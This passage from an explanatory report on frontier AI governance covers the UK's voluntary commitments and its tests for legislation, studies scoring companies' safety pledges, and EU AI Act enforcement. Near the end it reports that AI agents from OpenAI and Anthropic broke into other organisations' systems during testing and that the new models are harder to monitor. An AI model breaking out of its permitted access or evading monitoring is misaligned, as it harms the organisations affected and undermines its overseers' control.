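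At the summit, governments and companies agreed that both had a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release. Leading companies pledged to give AISI "priority access" to their systems. This pledge was more specific than most of those made in Washington because it named an outside body to examine the models. But "priority access" could mean a finished model delivered months before launch or a restricted version delivered the day before. If AISI found a dangerous capability, the UK government expected it to discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the rest of government, but AISI could not make the developer delay the release.

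The third set followed in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Sixteen organisations, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The organisations promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds.

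The Seoul commitments had the strongest wording of the three because they included both a deadline and a rule for stopping. But each company set its own thresholds and decided whether it had crossed them. A developer could comply by setting a high threshold, and outsiders would have had trouble showing that it had crossed a vague one.

Three months before the Seoul summit, the UK government warned that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems and that their commercial incentives might not match the public good. It also warned that voluntary measures would be much harder to manage if more firms began to compete. It expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured".

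### The tests for binding measures

The February 2024 response also stated when Britain might stop relying on promises. The UK government attached five conditions to any new law for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI:

1. Existing mitigations are no longer adequate.
2. The government has identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. The government is not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
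4. Existing legal powers cannot effectively reduce the risks.
5. The government is confident that binding measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

People often cite only the first four conditions, as a Commons committee did when it quoted the passage that May. The fifth matters because a minister could accept that the other four were met and still refuse to legislate on economic grounds. Meeting all five would not have guaranteed a bill, since ministers promised only to "consider" one.

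AISI's work could provide some of the evidence for the first test, such as how often its researchers can defeat a model's safeguards. But someone must still decide how many failures are too many, and the government had set no level of acceptable risk. The white paper had said only that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating some risk. The evidence also depended on the companies, because if a developer withheld a model from AISI, the institute could not run the tests that might show the model's safeguards were inadequate.

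Whether the second test was met depended largely on the government's own work. Ministers had a rough idea of whom a law should cover. They suggested thresholds combining the compute used to train a model with tests of what it could do in risky areas, and said these would have to change with the technology. They had not decided what duties to impose, who would enforce them or when a developer should have to pause. As long as the government left these questions unsettled, it could truthfully say that it had not yet identified a suitable measure.

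The third test is the easiest to measure. Officials could record which developers had published safety policies, which had given AISI a model before release and how many days its testers had. The wording also set a high standard, since ministers needed confidence in "all relevant parties". If they were 95% sure that each of seven developers would keep its promises, and each company acted independently, they could be only about 70% sure that all seven would (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). For the sixteen companies at Seoul, the figure falls to 44%. On a literal reading, voluntary measures could therefore fail the test even when every company looked reliable, although ministers never said how much confidence was "sufficient".

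This wording could also affect how the companies behaved. A developer had a strong reason to comply if it expected all its rivals to do so, because its own refusal might lead to a law that applied to them all. It had much less reason to comply if it expected one rival to refuse.

Lawyers could apply the fourth test by checking, for each serious risk, whether any regulator had the power to deal with it. The government had promised to review gaps in these powers with regulators. It had already said that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train the most powerful general-purpose systems, so the test was arguably close to being met when ministers published it.

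The fifth test called for a forecast of the benefits and drawbacks of a law that nobody had drafted. Economists could estimate how much compliance would cost, but applying the word "unduly" means deciding how much innovation is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk. Ministers may reasonably want to make that political judgment themselves.

The government had also reserved the other four judgments for itself, since each condition depended on what it had determined, identified or felt confident about. AISI would supply technical evidence, but no outside body was responsible for declaring that a test had been met.

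### Parliament's response

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had wanted a law sooner. In *The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report published on 31 August 2023, it accepted that starting with existing regulators was sensible, since new ones take time to set up. But it thought the white paper already risked falling behind the technology. It called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which would set out the government's plans for the last session before a general election. If ministers missed that chance, the committee calculated, Parliament could not pass a law until late 2025. By then the European Union and the United States might have set the rules that everyone else followed.

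The committee based its case for the proposed bill mainly on the "due regard" duty that the government had already said it expected to introduce, though it left room for further requirements. A bill with only that duty would have strengthened regulators' mandates without requiring frontier developers to do anything.

Sunak had told MPs in July that the government could probably do much of the early work, such as evaluating models, without legislation. His government replied to the committee in November that it would not rush to legislate, and the following month Donelan ruled out an AI bill before the election. However, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) quoted her as saying that "every Government will have to legislate eventually".

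The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords (2024) published its report on large language models in February, days before the government stated its tests. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* summarised the committee's warning that policy relied on too narrow a view of AI safety and that Britain could miss an "AI goldrush". The committee wanted ministers to give more attention to nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, and to developers' use of copyrighted work without permission.

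SCL, the Society for Computers & Law, reported that the peers thought catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out, partly because there were no good early warning signs. Despite their complaint about safety, the peers proposed mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models and powers for some regulators to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. On testing, the Lords committee asked for more compulsion than the Commons committee, which wanted the government to be ready to legislate if the existing approach failed.

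The House of Lords committee also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Officials needed the industry's expertise and could absorb its assumptions. The peers recommended that the department and regulators invite outside criticism of their policies and check how new rules would affect competition. Large developers might, for example, favour safety requirements that smaller rivals could not afford. A voluntary regime does not remove the problem, because AISI relied on the same few companies for access to their models and so had a reason to stay on good terms with them whether or not Parliament passed a law.

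The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee returned to the government's tests in its final report, published on 28 May 2024, after Sunak had called a general election for July. It asked the government to explain what would trigger a decision to legislate, including which measures of model performance or training compute the government would use. It also wanted the next government to give Parliament a quarterly review of relevant technical developments and whether the criteria had been met.

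Published triggers would have made the tests much easier to check, and quarterly reviews would have given ministers a regular chance to defend their judgment. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger, and ministers claimed only that, combined with capability tests, it could for now predict what a model could do "reasonably well". A fixed compute threshold could soon be out of date, and a company could design a model to stay just below it. The committee's proposal partly allowed for these problems, since crossing a trigger would have obliged ministers to explain themselves to Parliament but not to introduce a bill.

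The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was also worried about regulators' funding. Ministers had announced £10 million to help regulators deal with AI. The committee calculated that an equal share for each of the 14 regulators asked to publish AI plans would be about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. Ofcom's chief executive said any further work on AI would require new resources, as the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget flat in cash terms for years.

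The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee thought that the inner workings of some models would remain unexplainable, and that regulators should concentrate on testing what those models produced. AISI therefore needed access to the models. According to reports that Computer Weekly attributed to Politico, it was having difficulty testing future models before release. The committee did not establish that any company had refused access, but said that the reported difficulty was, "if accurate, a major concern".

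In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the press release for its report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused AISI pre-release access. Naming developers would have been an easy way to put pressure on companies that cared about their reputations, and it would have produced evidence for the third test. It might also have made developers more cautious about what they agreed to.

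The *Financial Times* had reported in April that officials were beginning to draft a law on the most powerful models, but ministers had not introduced one before the election. The Labour government that took office in July inherited the tests and the committee's questions about them. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply in January 2025, more than seven months after the report, as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

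## Mid-2024 to February 2026: a delayed bill and the record of voluntary commitments

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later, a supporter of the pledge complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that ministers had not kept it. By spring 2026 the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation, so Britain still relied on developers' promises. Researchers had begun to measure how well companies kept such promises, and Anthropic had withdrawn one of its most important promises.

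### A bill that never reached Parliament

Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, contained one line on AI regulation, a plan to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Later that month Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said ministers remained committed to a law, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025).

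The government made its firmest commitment in January 2025. It told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI needed specific legislation and that it would shortly consult on binding rules for the leading developers, as SCL reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Three days later, it gave spring 2025 as the consultation date in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a growth strategy by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Clifford's recommendation had been only to keep supporting AISI, but ministers added the legislation themselves, arguing that it would help the economy by giving companies certainty about the rules.

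They also intended to make AISI a statutory body. Statutory status would have made the institute harder for a later minister to close, but would not by itself have allowed AISI to demand a model. SCL described the aim as strengthening AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers.

The committee had asked which models AISI had been unable to test, and why. Ministers replied that AISI was working with several developers but that many details were too commercially sensitive to publish, according to a summary by the lawyer Whittaker in *Governance of AI*. The government promised a law but withheld evidence that would have helped Parliament judge whether voluntary access was working.

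The government held no consultation in spring 2025. In June, Tech Monitor reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year so that it could also cover copyright. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a minister told the House of Lords in July that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" and that a consultation would come, but by November ministers would not say when a bill might appear.

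On 3 December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the parliamentary session due to start in mid-2026, and that she preferred laws on specific problems such as children's safety online (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*).

Kendall's preference for specific laws did not explain what had happened to the manifesto bill, which was itself specific. Tech Monitor described the original plan as a short bill that would have required companies to submit large language models to AISI for evaluation. By the end of 2025, "the AI bill" could mean that bill, a larger one that included copyright, or a law covering AI in every sector. A minister could therefore rule out an "overarching" bill without saying whether the government had abandoned the one it had promised.

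In January 2026 a peer asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence (AI more capable than humans) seriously when they had not published a consultation. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that existing regulators covered most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills but no further regulation of AI. One bill would let businesses test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, as Osborne Clarke explained in *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

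### Why ministers held back

Many observers blamed the delay on pressure from Washington. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reported that in March 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons committee, warned that the delay might reflect a political effort to align with the Trump administration. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* noted that the press had connected the delay with a wish to avoid American tariffs. Davé (2026), in the law firm commentary *AI Report Card Update!*, suspected a "Washington effect" that had discouraged governments elsewhere from intervening.

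The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and its proponents mostly presented it as a suspicion. The government renewed its promise in January 2025, two months after Donald Trump won the presidential election, so his victory alone had not changed its position, but he had not yet taken office. In February, at an international summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and both the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. The consultation then missed its spring date.

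Growth policy explains at least as much of the delay. Ministers wanted to increase public computing capacity for AI twentyfold by 2030 and to attract private data centres. In January 2025 they thought a law for frontier developers would serve these aims. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* reports that by February 2026 a minister was promising only to legislate "where necessary", while avoiding stifling innovation and keeping the country competitive. That position was close to the last of the Conservatives' five tests. The economic and American explanations are hard to separate, since Tech Monitor reported that ministers wanted both to align with the United States and to avoid deterring AI companies from expanding in Britain.

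Of the reasons for the delay, copyright explains the least. Writers, musicians and other creators objected to developers training models on their work without permission, and a government source told *The Guardian* that ministers hoped to settle the dispute in the same bill. That may be why a short bill became a long one, but the consultation was already late by then. Adding the dispute to a safety bill probably made it harder to pass.

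The bill was delayed despite public support for regulation. An opinion article in Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), cited polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator. More than 100 parliamentarians had also backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Public support is easy to ignore when few voters choose a party because of the issue. LabourList blamed the delay on "competing priorities", a vague explanation but one consistent with the record. Davé reported that the government had met 38 of the action plan's 50 recommendations within a year, but only half of those on regulation.

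Each delay made a law less likely in the near future. Under the economic model of self-regulation, this reduced what developers could gain by making further voluntary commitments. It therefore became more important to know whether they were keeping their existing ones.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Wang, Huang and colleagues in August 2025, was the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept those commitments. It covered 16 companies. Seven had signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stored the weights securely, ran a programme to detect insider threats,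 and limited access to staff who needed it.

Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. The team excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers judged the company on its flagship model. They agreed on 363 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many disagreements arose because the promises were vague. For instance, the companies had committed to "advancing privacy" without specifying what would count.

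The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between the eight commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
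| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Using AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives both figures for model weights, the lower in the abstract and the higher in the results. The gap matches the difference between giving Palantir, a data-analysis company, none of the three points and giving it all of them. With either figure, the overall average rounds to 53%, and at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, which is meant to prevent irreversible thefts.

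The highest average is misleading. Many companies earned the points for marking audio and images only because they made no models that produced either. The eight companies that made such models still averaged 84%, partly because several followed an existing industry standard. Every company also earned the point for reporting what its models could do, which helps advertise them.

Companies did worse on promises that required them to open themselves to outside scrutiny. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only companies to show that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments.

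The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. King and Lenox found the reverse for members of Responsible Care, but the two results are not comparable because they measured pollution, while Wang and colleagues measured publication. Membership of the forum also helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks. Its members are mostly large developers to which all the commitments apply, whereas a promise to guard model weights means little to a company that hardly develops models.

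### What public documents cannot prove

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A developer might protect its weights well but not publish its methods, since a detailed account could help a thief. It might also have shared information with a government in confidence. Wang and colleagues accepted this but thought most companies could disclose more without harming themselves, because at least one company had already published something for every indicator on weights.

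A point also does not prove that a company's practice was good, because nobody inspected the companies' security or repeated their tests. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when other conduct seemed to contradict it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material. The researchers were stricter about some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce said its rewards for reporting security flaws met the commitment, but it received no point because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

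The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done and whether they would have done it anyway. The company would still be describing its own conduct. An inspector with access to a random sample of internal test records could learn more in a few days than an outsider could from all the published documents.

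These measurements describe the position at the end of 2024, and a company's conduct can change quickly. Google had earned six of the seven points for public reporting, but in March 2025 it released its Gemini 2.5 model without a safety card, a document explaining how it had tested the model. In the July debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer complained about the missing card and said Google had broken a promise made at Bletchley. Google's White House commitment to publish safety evaluations is the clearer standard for judging the release.

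Evidence from later in 2025 was also discouraging. The *December AI policy update* (2025) in Influence, a magazine for public relations professionals, reported new research that found declining transparency about models. Companies that publish less will score lower on a test like the one Wang and colleagues used, even if they are just as careful in private. A peer told the Lords in February 2026 that leading AI companies had repeatedly broken safety pledges. That may well be true, but examples don't show how often companies keep their pledges.

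### Safety frameworks that their authors can rewrite

A company's published safety framework can create some accountability without a law, because employees, journalists and customers can compare the company's later conduct with it. If the company had published nothing, its managers could defend each release on whatever grounds suited them at the time.

But a company that writes its own rule can also change it. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer in the earlier hospital example, has promised not to release any model that breaks into a mock hospital network in more than 25% of attempts. Its new model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. Larkspur could hold the model back, or it could publish a new framework with a limit of 40% and release the model a week later without breaking any promise then in force. The first framework would still have some value, because outsiders who compared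 the two versions would notice the change, but they could not make Larkspur justify it.

Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, several times. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, wrote that outside observers thought a May 2025 revision had weakened several commitments. The only criticism Rost cited was a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, so this is weak evidence of what experts thought of the changes. It is clearer that no outside body had the authority to demand an explanation for the changes or reject them.

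The February 2026 revision, version 3.0, was much more significant because it dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this condition is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued, less careful developers might release equally dangerous models a few months later. Anthropic would also have less money for safety research and less influence over the rest of the industry. A promise might be worse than none if the company's managers no longer believed it would reduce the danger, because governments could rely on it and then find that the company would not keep it.

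On the other hand, a pledge to pause matters most in a close race. A company with a long lead loses little by stopping for a few months, and version 3.0 keeps the pledge only for that situation. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, even if all would have preferred a general pause.

Continuing because a competitor is close also seems hard to reconcile with the rule for stopping that Anthropic had accepted at Seoul, although outsiders would struggle to prove a breach. If competition does make a unilateral pause pointless, that is a strong reason for a rule that binds every developer, which no company can impose on its own.

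Rost described how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve a plan setting out in advance how a manufacturer may update its AI software. The manufacturer can then make those updates without applying again, but any change outside the plan needs a new review. A similar rule could let AI developers improve their tests freely, while requiring outside approval to raise a danger threshold or delete a pledge to pause. This would resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, and would require a public body with the legal power to refuse such changes.

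### Rating the institutions

The main purpose of Rost's April 2026 paper was to judge AI governance by standards from political theory. It rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria. The voluntary commitments it examined included the White House and Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table compares Rost's ratings for these commitments with those for AISI and for the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices.

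| Criterion | Question | Company commitments | AISI | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Are there public reasons that those affected could accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, demand answers and impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Failing | Strong |
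| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions belong to the level of authority that can make them well? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Would the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Failing | Strained | Strained |

Company commitments had the worst ratings of the six arrangements. Rost's evidence included OpenAI's 2024 decision to dissolve the team that studied how to control far more capable AI. Senior safety researchers left, and nobody outside the company could require an explanation. Rost also found AISI vulnerable because ministers had created it without legislation and had already narrowed its mandate.

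Some of the ratings are debatable. Rost rated company commitments above AISI on corrigibility because developers can correct their own models. But the question is about an outside mechanism, and neither arrangement has one. Rost conceded that "failing" would have been a reasonable rating for the companies too.

AISI's better rating for accountability rests mainly on its published work and Parliament's scrutiny of the institute. These help Parliament hold AISI to account, but they do not oblige developers to answer to AISI. The companies' rating of "failing" may be harsher than Bovens's definition requires, since he counted bad publicity as a consequence.

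Rost acknowledged larger limitations. One person devised the framework, chose the cases and made all 36 ratings, and another analyst might have disagreed about the borderline ones. The arrangements for the most capable AI also happened to be voluntary, so the ratings cannot show whether companies' promises failed because the technology was hard to oversee or because nobody could enforce the promises. The FDA's good ratings suggest that legal powers help a great deal, but most of the devices it has authorised are much simpler than frontier models.

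The comparison also sets a harsh standard for arrangements that were meant to be temporary. The FDA has regulated products since 1906, while the White House commitments date from 2023, and the companies agreed to follow them only until regulations on the same issues came into force. An emergency agreement cannot have the democratic approval of an act of Parliament or Congress, so a low rating for legitimacy adds little beyond the fact that the agreement is voluntary. Building several layers of backup institutions would also make little sense for an arrangement that should last a year or two.

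Accountability and corrigibility cannot wait in the same way. A dangerous model can do as much harm in the first month of a temporary regime as ten years later, so from the start someone outside the company needs the power to question the developer and stop the release. The low ratings on these two criteria are fair, even if the exact labels are debatable. A government that cannot pass a full law in time could still pass a short one giving a minister emergency powers over a release.

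Rost did not include a criterion for how an arrangement ends, although this matters most for temporary arrangements. A fair assessment would consider whether the arrangement has an expiry date, who must decide on its replacement, and what happens if the replacement is late. The White House commitments had no expiry date. British ministers set a date for their consultation but missed it, and the developers' voluntary arrangements continued unchanged.

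## 2024 to 2026: binding law in the European Union, Japan and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its dates are set in law, so the EU could postpone them only by passing an amendment, as it did in 2026, whereas British ministers could miss their own date for a consultation without breaking any law. Most of the Act governs particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but a separate chapter governs the developers of general-purpose models. Japan and South Korea have also passed AI laws, with much weaker penalties or none.

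### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act applies to any "provider" that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere. Since 2 August 2025, every such provider has had basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, and can spread through the many products built on the model. It may harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

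*Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach this threshold in about 12 days. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

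The Act partly allows for the weaknesses of compute as a measure of danger. A provider above the threshold can try to avoid the heavier duties by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Below the threshold, the Commission must show that a model does present such a risk, so the threshold mainly decides who has to make the case. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation as training becomes more efficient.

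### Four duties and a voluntary code

*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, gives providers of these models four extra duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. They must record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

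Phrases such as "without undue delay" leave a developer unsure what it has to do. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. For example, it gives a company two days to make an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories also decide in advance which risks they will accept, write a safety framework, and send it to the AI Office.

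The four duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code, which is voluntary. Until a European technical standard exists, a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must persuade the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

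This arrangement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which companies write rules that a public body can enforce. It partly addresses the problem of companies rewriting their own safety frameworks. If Larkspur, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, raised its limit for successful break-ins from 25% to 40%, the Commission could ask whether the company was still reducing the risk as the law requires. But Larkspur would still have chosen both figures, whereas ministers would make that choice under the Commons committee's design for Britain.

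The reporting duty also has gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) described a comparison of the EU's incident rules with California's. The comparison found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that were each too small to report. Larkspur would therefore probably not have to report its 6 mock break-ins. The Commission could still find them if it asked for the company's test documentation and Larkspur had recorded the tests honestly.

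Researchers disagree about whether these rules will affect models sold outside Europe. According to Schwab and colleagues, one argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for European customers. By contrast, many companies applied the EU's data protection law worldwide because they had to rebuild their systems to comply, and running a second system would have saved them little. The opposing argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so it would be expensive for a signatory to make a less protected version for other markets. This second argument is stronger for safeguards built in during training than for filters that a developer can switch on or off by country.

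### What the Commission can do

For the first year, providers had these duties but the Commission could not enforce them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, its power to evaluate models began on 2 August 2026, along with its other enforcement powers over general-purpose models. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for models on the market before August 2025.

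The Commission will usually begin by requesting information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text, it can demand a provider's safety documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which allows for persuasion before a formal demand.

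If documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets it ask for the model's weights, its source code and as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. Britain's AISI can get similar access only if the developer agrees.

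The evaluators must be independent of the developers. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement may exclude some of the most experienced people, since developers already hire outside specialists to test their models.

*Article 93* in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to request specific safeguards from a provider after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although these are called "requests", the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

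In an emergency, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. It needs evidence of urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. An alarming test result would not be enough if the provider had met all its duties, but a provider that released a model with such a result without adequate safeguards would probably have breached its duty to reduce risk.

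### A fine for Larkspur

Suppose Larkspur sells a systemic-risk model in Europe and had worldwide turnover of €2 billion last year. The Commission asks for its test results, and the managers deliberately leave out the 6 break-ins. *Article 101* in the European Commission's text treats a misleading answer as grounds for a fine in its own right, so the Commission does not have to wait for someone to attack a real hospital. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

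maximum fine = max(0.03 × €2 billion, €15 million) = €60 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum can be severe. A company with a turnover of €40 million could in theory owe €15 million, or 37.5% of a year's sales. The Commission might impose much less, whichever limit applies, because it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the fine would be proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the company made under the Code, which gives developers another reason to sign it.

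Larkspur would receive the Commission's preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to answer them, in no more than 50 pages. It could challenge any fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the misconduct to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

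Even the maximum fine might not deter a company in a close race. If Larkspur would lose €10 million for each week it held the model back, a 13-week delay would cost it €130 million, more than twice the largest possible fine. It would also lose that money immediately, whereas a fine might come years later or not at all. For a large developer, losing access to the European market is probably the greater threat. But a ban would also hurt the businesses and hospitals that already rely on the model, so the Commission might hesitate to impose one.

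### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission gained these powers just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission did not name the companies, but its spokesman told AFP that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

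On 6 November, the Commission put more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

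A legal duty to report incidents is of little use if the company does not notice them, so the Commission also needs to know how well developers monitor their own models. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission's questions covered changes to the companies' safety practices and reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The replies to the Commission's request for information arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing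 the replies. It had not announced any proceedings or fined anyone.

Five months of correspondence is slow compared with the pace at which developers release models, although the Commission sent its first requests within four weeks of gaining the power. A quick fine would have been a poor sign if the Commission had not listened to the companies first. Whether the Commission checks the companies' answers will be a better test than its speed.

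Several campaign groups doubt that it can currently do so. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, they urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined the appeal.

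The Commission may also hold back for political reasons. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. The Commission has the statutory power to act, but it still has to decide whether a case is worth risking a trade dispute.

### Models that escape during testing

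The incidents also showed that it is unclear when the Act begins to apply to a model, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer can therefore argue that the Act did not cover a model that broke into another company's computers during testing, however serious the break-in was.

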